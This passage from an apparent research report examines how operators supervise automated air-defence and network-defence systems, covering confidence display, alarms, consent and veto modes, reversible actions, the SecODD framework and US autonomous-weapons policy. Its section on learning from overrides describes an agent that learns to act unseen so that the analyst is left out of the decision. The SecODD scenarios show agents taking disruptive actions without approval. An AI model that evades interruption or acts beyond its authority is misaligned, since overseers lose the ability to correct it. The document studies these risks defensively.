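Suppose 80 of the 100 tracks are familiar types, of which the classifier gets 78 right, and 20 are a new type, of which it gets 12 right. The total is 90, so the score is calibrated across all 100 tracks, but it is far too high for the new type. If a war reverses the proportions, the classifier will get only about 68 of the 100 right, and the screen will still show 90% for each one.

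Scores also become miscalibrated when the proportion of missiles changes. In a simulator where half of all objects are missiles and the rest are aircraft, a calibrated score of 90% means that a missile is nine times as likely as an aircraft to produce the evidence. In real airspace where one object in 1,000 is a missile, the same evidence implies a less than 1% chance that the object is a missile. Engineers can adjust the score if they know the new proportion, but they probably won't know it on the first day of a war.

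Showing the operator a system's confidence may not help, even if that confidence is perfectly calibrated. In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024), 131 students chose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. A simulated adviser recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. About half the students also saw whether the adviser was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They were told that these labels meant it was right 90% and 60% of the time, which was exactly true on average.

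Students did respond to the labels. They rejected 74% of wrong recommendations labelled somewhat confident and 64% of those labelled highly confident. But they also accepted fewer right recommendations under the lower label, 87% against 91%. Their d′ was about the same under both labels, and students who saw labels did no better overall than students who did not. In an earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter, which Tatasciore and colleagues describe, pilots who were shown an icing aid's confidence followed less bad advice, but many also rejected all its low-confidence advice, even when it was correct.

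A calibrated score is still worth computing, because the software can use it to apply the cost rule itself and hold a doubtful launch for approval. The operator can improve on the software's decision only if they know something the score doesn't take into account.

### Warnings about unfamiliar inputs

A separate score can show how closely an input resembles the training data. The skin cancer display that Ventura and colleagues tested included such a score, computed from a real neural network. At each layer, the software found the training images whose internal representations were most similar to the new image's, then measured how consistent the pattern was across layers. One image scored 98 out of 100 for melanoma but only 11 for reliability. Showing the operator a low reliability score beside a high classification score would also help in the earlier example, where the speed-based classifier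 confidently labelled an allied interceptor a missile.

All participants saw the reliability score, so the experiment can't show how they would have done without it. Even with the score, their trust did not become better calibrated.

Other detectors measure an input's distance from the training data in a single step, or check whether several models disagree about it. They are generally better at detecting inputs that are very different from the training data than those that are only slightly different, such as a new variant of a known jet. A defence crew is more likely to meet the slightly different ones.

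False alarms are the larger practical problem. Researchers commonly set a detector's threshold so that it accepts 95% of familiar inputs and flags the other 5%, then report how many unfamiliar inputs it misses. If one track in 1,000 is unfamiliar, the crew gets about 50 false flags and at most one correct flag per 1,000 tracks. Engineers could choose a threshold that produces only one false flag per 1,000 tracks, but the detector would then miss more unfamiliar tracks. A detection rate is therefore of little use to a battery unless it was measured at a false-alarm rate the crew could tolerate.

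A correct flag means that the object is unlike the classifier's training data, but the label may still be right. Either a new enemy missile or an ally's new jet could trigger the flag, so the operator still has to work out what the object is.

### Reasons for a classification

Much of the military research on explanations follows a model by Jessie Chen and colleagues, which adds information in three levels: the automation's goals, its reasoning, and the outcomes it expects. *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) found that people managing several unmanned vehicles performed better with more of this information, without taking longer or having a higher workload. Earlier research had found increases in both. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (Chen, Barnes and colleagues, 2017)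 also concluded that workload need not rise. Adding the agent's uncertainty to the screen did not further increase trust.

The experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues shows more precisely what people gained. With little explanation, students saw only how heavily the adviser weighted each criterion, such as fuel use. With full explanation, they also saw bar graphs of its calculations, including factors such as rain. If the adviser had overlooked the rain, the rain symbol was missing from the graph. These are the results for students who saw no confidence labels:

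| | Little explanation | Full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 85% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time per correct decision | 11.9 s | 10.7 s |
| Workload (1 to 10) | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.3 | 2.6 |

Overall, students chose the better vehicle on about 82% of missions when the advice came with little explanation and 87% when it came with full explanation. They had chosen it 84% of the time during practice without any advice, so advice with little explanation saved time but apparently did not improve their choices.

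In supervisory terms, the full explanation reduced false overrides but did not help students catch more errors. They accepted more than a quarter of the wrong advice even though the graph showed the mistake. The increase in trust was partly justified, since students became better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ rose from 1.8 to 2.2). But they also became more willing to agree with the adviser, so nearly all of the gain came from accepting more of the right advice. Tatasciore and colleagues also cite an experiment by Bhaskara and others in which people given more explanation rejected wrong advice less often.

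A learned defensive system might do worse than this simulated adviser, whose graph showed its actual calculation. If a generated explanation left out what caused the classification, the operator could find the system more persuasive without being better able to check it.

### When explanation costs time or attention

Some studies have found that explanations slow people down. Helldin's thesis, *Transparency for future semi-automated systems*, reports that explanations can help operators perform better and calibrate their trust, but may also mean more work and slower decisions. Fighter pilots who tested a target classification aid got the most classifications right when it showed sensor values and their history as well as a suggested class. But they took longer than with plain text and no suggestion, and reported slightly more work.

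The most discouraging results come from *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2026), a study from the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory. It tested 24 Army aviators on simultaneous tasks, some of which the automation could take over. Displays of the automation's state and reasoning increased the aviators' workload, made them worse at monitoring the system, and worsened their understanding of the situation. The study recommends showing such information only in selected phases or on demand.

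The results may differ from those of the unmanned-vehicle experiments because the tasks differed. The students had one recommendation to check, so an explanation helped them check it. The aviators were busy with other tasks, and reading about the automation competed with those. An air defence operator may be in the students' position when there is one track on the screen, and in the aviators' position during a raid.

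The placement of information may matter as much as the amount. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviewed 17 experiments. Nuclear operators noticed more problems and responded faster when the automation's activity appeared next to the equipment it controlled. They noticed fewer problems and checked less when dedicated displays showed the activity of automation running the whole plant. The automation also differed, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of placement.

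Van de Merwe and colleagues found a trend in favour of transparency, and only two experiments in which it increased workload. However, 12 of the 17 experiments used participants who were not experts. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and did not establish that transparency improves performance on average. Together with Vogl's results, these findings are a good reason to test each item on a screen separately rather than assume that more transparency is better.

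The form of an explanation can matter too. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* attributes its participants' faster decisions and lower workload to its use of icons and graphics, where other experiments had mostly used text. Hiding the recommendation to make people think for themselves has limited promise. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found signs that people studied the extra information more closely when the recommendation was hidden, but the information improved their decisions only when a recommendation came with it.

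Better explanations don't make up for a shortage of time. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds to accept or reject advice. People used the advice less accurately with 12 seconds, which may be more than twice as long as a missile operator has. Transparency helped, but not enough to offset the harm from the shorter limit.

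### Sensor data and the health of the sensors

Measurements such as height and speed let an operator check a label without relying on what the classifier reports about its own decision. They help most when they come from a source that the classifier does not use. A bearing from another radar could have revealed the misalignment of the launcher that shot down Flight 752, whereas more detail from the launcher's own radar would have contained the same error.

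Raw data take time to interpret, so the display should do the simple processing for the operator. The Vincennes consoles showed altitude as a number, so a crew member had to compare successive readings to see that the aircraft was climbing. A line tracing the last minute of altitude would have shown the climb at a glance.

The operator also needs to know whether the sensors are working, as the unreported equipment faults on USS Gettysburg showed. Equipment can be switched on and still fail to display replies, so a count of how many known friendly aircraft have answered recently is more useful than a green "operational" light. If 19 of the last 20 answered, a missing reply is 20 times as likely from a missile that never replies as from a friendly jet. If only 8 of 20 answered, it is less than twice as likely, and the screen should present "no reply" as weak evidence.

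Automation can hide such faults. Hawley and colleagues cite the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's warning that automatic control can compensate for a developing failure until it is too late to correct. Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to signal clearly when they were drifting towards failure. A learned classifier that tolerates missing inputs poses a similar risk, since it can keep producing normal-looking labels after a sensor has dropped out. The display should also mark missing data as missing, unlike the zero scores in the Cloudflare outage.

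Health indicators can fail as well, especially if they depend on the same computer or data link as the sensors they monitor.

### The next action and the current mode

In veto mode, the operator needs to know what the system will do if nobody intervenes, and when. "Fires at track 12 in 9 seconds" is clearer than a classification that leaves the operator to work out what will happen and when. Van de Merwe and colleagues describe experiments in which operators of unmanned aircraft had better situation awareness when they could see the aircraft's past, present and projected flight path.

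There seems to be little public evidence on whether a countdown helps people veto a weapon, and it could do some harm. In the second experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, people with on-screen timers agreed with more bad advice, but they also had a time limit that the other participants did not. A missile operator has a time limit with or without a countdown, and an operator who can't see how much time is left may spend the last useful seconds on a check they can't finish.

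A mode indicator should also show what the system will do. Hawley and colleagues advise making clear whether a person or the computer is responsible for each action. Showing only the word "automatic" makes a mode error more likely. In 2003, "Will fire when launchers go to ready" would have been a more useful message for Patriot's tactical director.

A learned policy may have no named modes, but the screen can at least show which version of the model is running and when it last changed. The model's known limits are harder to display, since people stop reading a permanent list of caveats. It would be better to show a limit only when it applies to the current track, for example "Not tested on aircraft of this type".

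### Alarms

False alarms make operators less likely to respond to real ones. James Bliss and colleagues reported in 1995 that most people respond to alarms about as often as the alarms are true. Suppose a defensive system raises 1,000 alarms in a year and 20 are real. An operator who behaves this way would respond to about 20 alarms at random, with less than a 50% chance of responding to even one real alarm that year.

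Graded alarms can make better use of the same amount of attention. Suppose the software can sort the 1,000 alarms into 25 "warnings", of which 15 are real, and 975 "cautions", of which 5 are real. The operator still responds to 20 alarms, now about 15 warnings and 5 cautions, and on average 9 of the 20 are real. However, almost every real threat among the cautions goes unanswered, so the design depends on how well the software sorts the alarms.

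Tatasciore and colleagues mention experiments by Wiczorek and Manzey in which people did better with graded alarms than with on-off ones. But Bartlett and McCarley found no benefit from showing graded levels of certainty in an aid for judging coloured dots. Grading probably helps when people can use it to pick out the cases that deserve a closer look and have further information to check, which the dot task did not provide.

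A learned defence should also group its alarms. If a new type of aircraft arrives in a formation of eight, the classifier may treat all eight as unfamiliar, and eight alarms would use up the time the operator needs to investigate the cause. One alarm for the formation would be enough. Sound or vibration, which sped up reactions in the driving studies, is worth reserving for the highest grade.

### One screen for two time windows

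In the earlier worked example, the operator of a battery facing a single missile had 40 seconds if the missile was slow and 5 if it was fast. The design below is for a learned classifier in veto mode. It is inferred from the research, and most of the experiments behind it gave people 12 seconds or more.

| On the screen | 40 seconds | 5 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Map | Track, friendly aircraft and their planned routes | Track and nearest friendly route |
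| Next action | "Fires in 31 seconds unless stopped" | "Fires in 4 seconds unless stopped" |
| Label | "Missile", with confidence score and next most likely label | "Missile" |
| Evidence against the label | All conflicting facts, from each source | The strongest one |
| Height and speed | Numbers and a line for the last minute | Dropped, unless they conflict with the label |
| Friend-or-foe result | Reply, and how many known friends are answering | "No reply", greyed out if the equipment is unreliable |
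| Unfamiliar input | Warning, with the measurement that is unusual | Warning only |
| Reasons for the label | Main measurements, as icons | Dropped |
| Model version and sensor details | In a side panel | Dropped |

With 40 seconds, the operator can spend the first ten or so working out what is happening, then compare the label with the conflicting evidence and perhaps call another unit. The confidence score is mainly meant to help the operator decide whether to make that call.

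An operator with 5 seconds spends about half of them just reacting, which leaves time for perhaps one comparison. The software should therefore search for facts that contradict its own label and display the strongest. For the British Tornado, this might have been "Matches published return route". *Supporting detection of hostile intentions*, by Patton, Wickens and colleagues, found that people identified a hostile ship faster and more accurately when software highlighted the most likely one. But they often went along with the software's choice. The display should make the contradicting fact as prominent as the target, because highlighting the target alone could make the operator more likely to fire.

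An enemy could exploit this by flying along a friendly route so that the operator doubts a correct label. Operators would also ignore the line, as they do other alarms, if it appeared on most tracks. Engineers would have to set the threshold for showing it using recorded traffic and the relative harm of the two mistakes.

The display should omit the confidence score because the operator can't investigate why it is low in five seconds, and the software can use the score to hold the launch instead. It should also omit the reasons for the system's advice because they take time to read and mostly help people accept correct advice. Sensor and model details matter as much as before, but the crew has to check them before the missile appears.

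The display should switch between layouts automatically. *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues) found that letting people choose how much information they saw did not make them more accurate than a fixed setting did. Choosing also takes time. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* (Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares, 2025) proposes that displays for autonomous ships adapt to estimates of the operator's mental state. For a missile crew, a fixed rule based on time is easier to learn than an adaptive display and less likely to surprise them. Each item should also stay in the same place in both layouts, so that the operator never has to look for it.

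The rule should use the seconds available per track rather than the seconds until launch, so the operator would see the shorter layout if eight slow missiles arrived together.

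## How the power to stop the system is arranged

A display helps only if the operator can still act on what it shows. That depends on what the system does when nobody responds, which parts of an engagement the operator can change, and what people decided before the attack began.

### When the operator is late

If the operator responds too late, the system does not act in consent mode but does in veto mode. The less harmful default depends on how often the system is wrong. Under the earlier cost rule, the average cost of a late response is (1 − p) × Cs in consent mode and p × Cw in veto mode, where p is the chance that the system is wrong, Cw is the cost of a wrong action and Cs is the cost of a needless stop. Veto mode is therefore the better default when p is below Cs / (Cw + Cs). An attentive supervisor should intervene above this same threshold, so the default should be whatever a sensible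 person would choose without having looked at the track.

Suppose the operator is late for 100 decisions, and a wrong action does nine times as much harm as a needless stop. The table shows the harm, with one needless stop as the unit.

| Share of decisions that are wrong | Harm in consent mode | Harm in veto mode |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | 9 |
| 10% | 90 | 90 |
| 20% | 80 | 180 |

An organisation can use different modes for different kinds of track. Since 2003, the US Army has engaged aircraft manually and ballistic missiles automatically, which is roughly what this rule recommends, as long as the tracks are labelled correctly. In the earlier example, the system was wrong about 40% of the tracks that had not answered a friend-or-foe challenge, so all tracks that do not answer belong in consent mode, even if the rest stay in veto mode.

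Operators are most likely to respond late during a raid. This favours veto mode if nearly all the tracks are hostile at that time, but it may not if friendly aircraft are also returning, as they were near USS Gettysburg.

Most experiments on the two modes come from aviation, where researchers call them management by consent and management by exception. The automation in these experiments was not learned. Olson and Sarter surveyed airline pilots in 2000 and found that they generally preferred management by consent, though workload, time pressure and the importance of the task affected the preference. A year later they published an experiment in which pilots had to approve changes that the cockpit automation proposed. Some proposals conflicted with the pilots' goals or would have had unexpected effects, and pilots often approved these without noticing the problem.

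Ruff, Narayanan and Draper directly compared consent mode, veto mode and manual control in 2002. Twelve people each controlled one, two or four simulated drones, with a decision aid that was right either always or 95% of the time. Performance was best in consent mode, but the mode's effects on workload and situation awareness depended on the other conditions. Because the experiment was small and involved no incoming missiles, it only modestly supports using consent mode in air defence. Together, these studies suggest that consent mode protects better against an absent operator than against an inattentive one.

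### Few places to intervene

Patriot's automatic mode lets the crew veto an engagement, but Hawley argues that the mode has too few "decision leverage points", places where operators can influence the engagement logic as it runs. By the time the crew can veto an engagement, the computer has classified the track and selected it as a target.

Suppose such a system mislabels eight returning jets as missiles. An operator who has to halt each engagement separately must take eight correct actions within seconds. Leaving automatic mode takes one action, but it also turns off the automatic defence against real missiles. A control that held fire in one sector, or on everything arriving along one route, would protect the jets and leave the rest of the defence running.

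Hawley does not want to abolish automatic operation, and he warns that operators who trust the system too little can also do harm by restricting it too much. Each extra control gives the crew another setting to remember, and a safeguard can hide which mode the system is in, as the launcher standby did in 2003.

### Limits set beforehand

Hours before an attack, while there is time to consult other units, a commander can restrict where, when and against what a system may act on its own. Suppose 80% of friendly flights follow published return routes and 2% of enemy missiles cross them. Using consent mode along those routes protects that 80% of flights from an unapproved launch and slows the response to only 2% of missiles. The British Tornado was on such a route when Patriot shot it down. An enemy who learns the routes will send more of its missiles along them, so planners would have to change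 the routes often.

Time limits work in a similar way. A battery could enter automatic mode only after another sensor had warned of a missile launch, and would return to consent mode after ten minutes unless someone renewed the permission.

Limits on target type are weaker for a learned system, because the classifier that might be wrong also determines the type. Limits on measured quantities, such as speed, are safer. A rule against automatic fire at anything slower than 1,000 metres per second would protect practically every crewed aircraft, however the classifier labelled it. The rule would also cover cruise missiles and many anti-radiation missiles, which the system could then engage only with the crew's consent.

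A limit set in written instructions erodes more easily than one built into software. When the Army first fielded Patriot, it told crews not to use automatic mode. The mode stayed available, and crews turned it on against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991. According to Hawley, the apparent success made the Army complacent, and it kept relying on automatic mode without preparing crews to supervise it.

### Actions that can be undone

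A system can also take a mild action immediately and leave the drastic one to a person. Suppose a network defence raises 100 alarms, each for a different computer, and 20 are real. Wiping a healthy computer loses 10 hours of work, isolating it for a few minutes loses half an hour, and letting a real intruder spread while an analyst investigates loses 30 hours. Wiping all 100 computers immediately would lose 800 hours on the healthy ones. Waiting for the analyst would lose 600 hours to real intruders. Isolating all 100 immediately and wiping only those the analyst confirms are compromised would lose 40 hours on the healthy ones.

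This advantage depends on how quickly people can reverse many actions. If a faulty update made the software isolate 5,000 laptops, an analyst would need 167 hours to release them all at two minutes each. A cap on isolations per hour would keep the mistake small enough to undo, but it would also slow the response to a real outbreak.

Weapons offer fewer reversible steps. One is to abort a weapon in flight. Another is to launch an interceptor that can return and land if its operators decide not to use it, such as Roadrunner, which the US defence company Anduril unveiled in 2023. A crew could launch such an interceptor early and investigate the target while the interceptor is in flight. Jamming a drone's radio link is milder than shooting it down, but the drone may still crash, and jamming can interfere with friendly equipment.

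### Sending only some cases to the operator

The system could also decide most cases itself and refer the rest to a person. *Task load dependent decision referrals for joint binary classification in human-automation teams* (Kaza, Le Ny and Mahajan, 2025) works out which cases to refer when people make more mistakes as their workload grows.

Their method gives every case a referral index, the expected cost if the automation decides minus the expected cost if the person does. If q is the automation's estimate of the chance that an object is hostile, and w is the number of cases referred, the index is

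R(q, w) = min{12q, 8(1 − q)} − [8(1 − q) × F(w) + 12q × (1 − T(w))]

Here 12 is the penalty for calling a hostile object harmless, and 8 is the penalty for the opposite mistake. T(w) is the share of hostile objects that a person with w cases recognises, and F(w) is the share of harmless ones that the person calls hostile. For each possible workload w, the software adds up the w highest indices, then picks the workload with the largest total. Kaza and colleagues proved that this minimises the expected penalty under their assumptions.

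A person who correctly followed the experiment's instructions would recognise 87% of hostile objects and mislabel 4.6% of harmless ones. At those rates, an object with a 40% chance of being hostile has an index of about 4.0, so referring it to a person helps a lot. An object with a 2% chance has an index slightly below zero, so the automation should decide.

Referring more cases than a person can handle quickly removes the benefit of referral. Kaza and colleagues found that people's results roughly matched a simple model in which each case takes 12 seconds, so a person finishes 10 in a two-minute round. The experiment's software labelled unfinished cases at random. Under that model, referring 15 of the 40% cases instead of 10 gains nothing, because a random label is as bad on average as the automation's own decision. If the automation's confidence in the extra five were any higher, referring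 them would make the results worse.

In the main experiment, 15 people classified objects on a simulated radar screen in 24 two-minute rounds, each starting with a batch of 30 objects. The researchers kept the data from 14 participants. In half the rounds, the software referred seven objects at random, and in the other half it used the index and rarely referred more than nine. Costs were lower in the indexed rounds (t = 25.6, p < 0.001). In separate computer simulations, the method cut costs by at least 15% compared with random referral. Referring a fixed number of cases chosen by the index did almost as well, so most of the gain came from choosing the right cases rather than from varying the workload.

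The automation in the human experiment was a short decision tree with written thresholds, not a learned model. The researchers excluded participants who completed less than 55% of the tasks, which removed 10 of the 28 people in the earlier experiment that measured performance under load. Those are the people most likely to be late, so the estimates are probably too favourable for a real crew.

For a learned classifier, the larger problem is that the estimate q can be wrong even when it is close to 0 or 1. The speed-based classifier in the earlier example assigned a probability of over 99.9999% that an allied interceptor was a hostile missile, so it would never have referred that track. Referral by uncertainty catches errors only when the classifier's estimate is uncertain. To catch high-confidence errors, designers would also have to refer inputs unlike the training data, and perhaps a few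 cases at random.

### A simple controller in reserve

In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha described an arrangement called Simplex, in which a complex controller normally runs a machine and a simple one stands by. Engineers verify the simple controller by proving that it meets its specification. A monitor tracks the machine's state and switches to the simple controller before the machine reaches a state from which that controller could not keep it safe.

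Suppose a learned controller steers an interceptor drone that must stay inside a boundary. The drone flies at 50 metres per second, the simple controller needs 200 metres to turn it around, and switching controllers takes half a second, so the monitor must hand over control at least 225 metres from the boundary. This works without anyone having to understand the learned controller or react in time.

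The arrangement suits flying because an aircraft's position can be measured and turning back is usually safe. But no instrument measures whether a defensive system has mislabeled an object, and holding fire isn't safe when a missile is on its way. A battery could fall back on a narrow written rule, such as engaging only objects on a ballistic path above a certain speed, but verifying that the system follows the rule doesn't show that the rule is wise. Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles might well have passed verification, since the computer seems to have applied them to the Tornado as written.

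In a network, the monitor could restrict the defence to sending alerts after the defence had isolated 20 computers in an hour. That would contain a malfunction, but a fast-spreading attack would also cause the defence to reach that limit, and an intruder might trigger the restriction on purpose.

### SecODD, a proposal for network defence

Kang, Yun and Choi (2026), in *SecODD*, combine several of these ideas in a framework for autonomous network defence. They borrow from self-driving cars the "operational design domain", the set of conditions in which a car may drive itself. For a network agent, the permitted domain is a set of allowed combinations:

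ODD ⊆ A × T × D × P

A stands for the kinds of asset, T for periods of time, D for the sensitivity of the data and P for the responses. In the example, the agent may isolate test computers during normal supervised operation. It may not revoke passwords and other credentials across the whole organisation, and it needs two people's approval to act on customer-facing services. During maintenance or a migration, or if it lacks current information about planned changes, it may only advise. An exception can widen the domain in an emergency, for instance to let the agent isolate a live server when there are severe signs of ransomware and recent proof that the relevant systems are intact.

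The agent is always in one of four control states:

| State | What the agent may do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory | Propose actions | Approve each one |
| Reversible automated | Act if the action can be undone within a set time | Override or roll back |
| High-impact automated | Take serious actions authorised in advance | Review every action afterwards |
| Halt | Almost nothing | Investigate before restoring its authority |

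Advisory is consent mode. For every state, the organisation also estimates the probability of a timely override:

P_int = Pr(a qualified person overrides within τ | state, time)

where τ is the time allowed. The estimate comes from records of how fast people acknowledged alerts, tests of the override channel and confirmation that someone qualified was on call. In the default audit, 95% of responses must arrive within τ.

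Staff must rehearse rolling back every reversible action. If a rehearsal fails or takes too long, the agent loses its authority to act automatically until it passes a new test. High-impact actions need a documented fallback that limits the damage. A qualified operator must be able to halt the agent through at least two independent channels, so that one failed login page can't lock staff out, as happened to some Cloudflare customers. Halting must also reduce the agent's authority without opening new routes for an attacker.

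After an incident, auditors score how far the organisation that deployed the agent has to answer for the action:

L = a × (1 if the action was outside the domain) + b × (1 − P_int) + c × (1 if a required safeguard failed)

The organisation or its regulator chooses the weights a, b and c. The seven required safeguards include tamper-evident logs, independent evaluation and prompt updates. Kang and colleagues present L as a way to structure an investigation, not to calculate damages.

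Requiring a figure for P_int is useful, but the evidence given for it mostly concerns whether analysts have the authority and time to intervene, not whether they understand the alert. If analysts respond in time to 98% of actions but recognise only half of the wrong ones, the chance that they effectively override a wrong action is 49%.

### A false ransomware alarm

Kang and colleagues evaluated SecODD on two invented scenarios and derived the audit results from assumptions they chose. The evaluation therefore shows how the framework classifies a failure, but not whether it would prevent one.

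In one scenario, an approved migration renames large numbers of files on a critical application server. An agent in the reversible state detects the renaming, a common sign of ransomware. It isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes the account the application runs under, which cuts off a service that customers use.

The audit checks the control state first and then the domain. The action fails the domain check because the organisation had not entered the migration period there, so the agent acted without information it needed. We assume that the logs are complete, people could respond in time and the rollback works, so the other checks pass. The organisation bears most of the responsibility because it did not connect its change calendar to the agent. The supplier should have tested how the agent handles unusual but harmless activity.

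Kang and colleagues recommend that the agent switch to advisory mode whenever information about planned changes is missing. It should also need two independent signs of ransomware before it isolates anything, and lose its authority to act automatically on a type of server after repeated false alarms there. Suppose each sign appears in 90% of real attacks and 1% of harmless events. If the signs are independent, requiring both reduces false alarms to 0.01% of harmless events and detection to 81% of attacks. But a migration could easily produce both signs at once, because it renames files and rewrites them in bulk. The calendar of planned changes is the better remedy because it adds a different kind of evidence.

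The scenario also exposes two weaknesses in the framework. Elsewhere, Kang and colleagues list freezing a critical application's account as a high-impact action, but here the agent does it in the reversible state. If they can place the same action in two categories, a busy security team probably will too. The emergency exception is also a problem because a convincing false alarm produces severe signs of ransomware too.

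The supervisor is worse off in Kang and colleagues' other scenario. Clock drift after maintenance makes legitimate logins fail, and the agent locks out users across the organisation. It consults a person only afterwards, too late to prevent the lockout. They would take this action away from the agent and require approval from two people.

### When a system learns from overrides

A system that keeps learning may learn from overrides. If an override usually means less reward, training can favour behaviour that avoids overrides, even if nobody intended this and the system has no concept of a supervisor.

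Orseau and Armstrong analysed the problem in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). In their example, a robot gets a larger reward for carrying boxes in from outside than for sorting them indoors. When it rains, a person shuts it down and brings it inside. These interruptions lower the average reward for outdoor work, so the robot learns to stay indoors. They call an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't stop it from eventually learning the behaviour that would be best without them.

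Whether an agent has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard reinforcement learning methods, both estimate the value of an action as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows. Q-learning assumes the best available action follows, while Sarsa uses the action that actually followed, even if a person forced it.

Suppose a network agent can open a case, which an analyst sees, and then isolate the computer for a reward of 10. The analyst stops half of these isolations, and the agent then gets 0. The agent can instead block one port without the analyst seeing, for a reward of 6. With a discount factor of 0.9, Q-learning values opening a case at 0.9 × 10 = 9, so the agent keeps opening cases. Sarsa values it at 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, so the agent learns to block the port, which keeps the analyst out of the decision.

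Orseau and Armstrong proved that Q-learning is safely interruptible and that ordinary Sarsa is not, though a modified version is. The proof assumes a limited number of situations, all of which the agent can recognise and visits repeatedly. Interruptions must leave the agent enough room to explore, and the guarantee concerns what it learns in the long run. An interruption may force an action but must not change the reward for it. If engineers subtract points for every override, Q-learning will also learn to avoid overrides.

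Automated network defenders rarely meet these conditions. They observe only part of the network and usually rely on neural networks, for which the proof does not hold. Many also learn from the actions actually taken, as Sarsa does. Training an agent only in a simulator and freezing it before deployment avoids the problem until engineers retrain it on operational records.

Engineers who ignore overrides lose information, because a correct override shows that the system made a mistake. But treating every override as a correction would be worse. In the earlier example, with 10 wrong decisions in 1,000, about six in seven overrides were mistakes, and a classifier trained on them would learn mostly wrong answers. Engineers should keep overrides out of the reward, investigate what happened, and train on the findings. They should also investigate some decisions that nobody overrode, or the system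 will learn only about the cases that made a supervisor suspicious.

### Changing a learned agent's priorities

Operators may want to redirect an agent without stopping it or retraining it. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, tested a way to do this with learned agents in a simulated network. The agent's policy gives each possible action a probability. A second policy favours actions that serve a chosen priority, such as keeping data confidential, and the software mixes the two:

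π = (1 − α) × π_trained + α × π_priority

At α = 0 the agent behaves as trained, and at α = 1 it follows only the priority. An adaptive version uses α = 0 until an attacker compromises a relevant server, then switches to 1.

The researchers deliberately left three important servers out of the agent's original reward, so the reward gave it no incentive to protect them. The table shows results for confidentiality in a network of 16 computers. The task score is a penalty, so scores closer to zero are better.

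| Method | Steps that served the priority | Original task score | Loss on the three servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| As trained | 0% | −588 | 0.61 |
| Equal mix (α = 0.5) | 53% | −991 | 0.29 |
| Priority only (α = 1) | 100% | −3,648 | 0.27 |
| Adaptive | 52% | −970 | 0.28 |
| Retrained with a bonus for the priority | 90% | −723 | 0.27 |

An equal mix gave nearly as much protection as following the priority alone and did much less harm to the original task. Retraining did better than the equal mix in this small network, but it takes time and has to be repeated when priorities change. It also failed in larger networks. With 46 computers and availability as the priority, the retrained agent served the priority in only 6% of steps, against 50% for the equal mix. However, the equal mix did much worse on the original task, scoring −11,627 against the retrained agent's −2,974.

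Patriot's automatic mode lacked intermediate controls like this dial. The dial also keeps operators' corrections out of training, so the agent can't learn to avoid them. But the adaptive version reacts only after an attacker has reached a server, which is at least one step late. Because no human operators took part, Mujtaba and colleagues show that the agent responds to the dial but don't show whether an analyst under attack would know where to set it.

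### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, currently published as *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It covers weapons whether or not they use learned models, but it excludes cyberspace capabilities, so it doesn't govern software that defends military networks.

The directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", but it does not require a person to approve each engagement. In 2021 a colonel in the Pentagon's counter-drone office said that a human had to authorise engagements, a claim that CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls "simply wrong".

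A weapon must also complete engagements within a time and area that match its commander's intentions. If it cannot, it must stop or request the operator's input. Its display must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system performs, and there must be clear procedures for turning functions on and off. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service.

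Weapons that defend bases and crewed vehicles against "time-critical or saturation attacks" are exempt from that senior review if an operator supervises them and they target objects rather than people. The Department of Defense's 2012 version exempted the local defence of crewed bases and vehicles. The 2023 version extended the exemption to weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles and to weapons located away from the base they protect.

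Exempt weapons still need testing, training and usable controls. The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that operators can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". This comes close to requiring an effective override, but it concerns the design and sets no required success rate. The defences that leave the least time for an override can skip the senior review, which checks before a weapon enters service that its controls and training have been shown to allow human judgement.

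The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive the review in cases of urgent military need. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, Congress now requires notice of any waiver within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration. Human Rights Watch (2023) wants transparent reviews, limited use of waivers, and a treaty to regulate such weapons. The reviews are hard to judge from outside. A Pentagon statement quoted by Breaking Defense implied that no weapon had yet gone through review, though later statements were more ambiguous.

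On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update its autonomous weapons directive within 90 days and review it every year (DefenseScoop, *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy*, 2026). According to Senator Ruben Gallego's office, one aim was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". Gallego warned that weaker safeguards could lead to friendly fire, and that an enemy might deliberately trigger accidents to turn host countries against US forces. The same month, Coons and Reed (2026) proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, which would put requirements for reviewing and verifying such weapons into law.

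The update was still pending in late July, according to *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026). The deadline passed on 3 September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued a new version.

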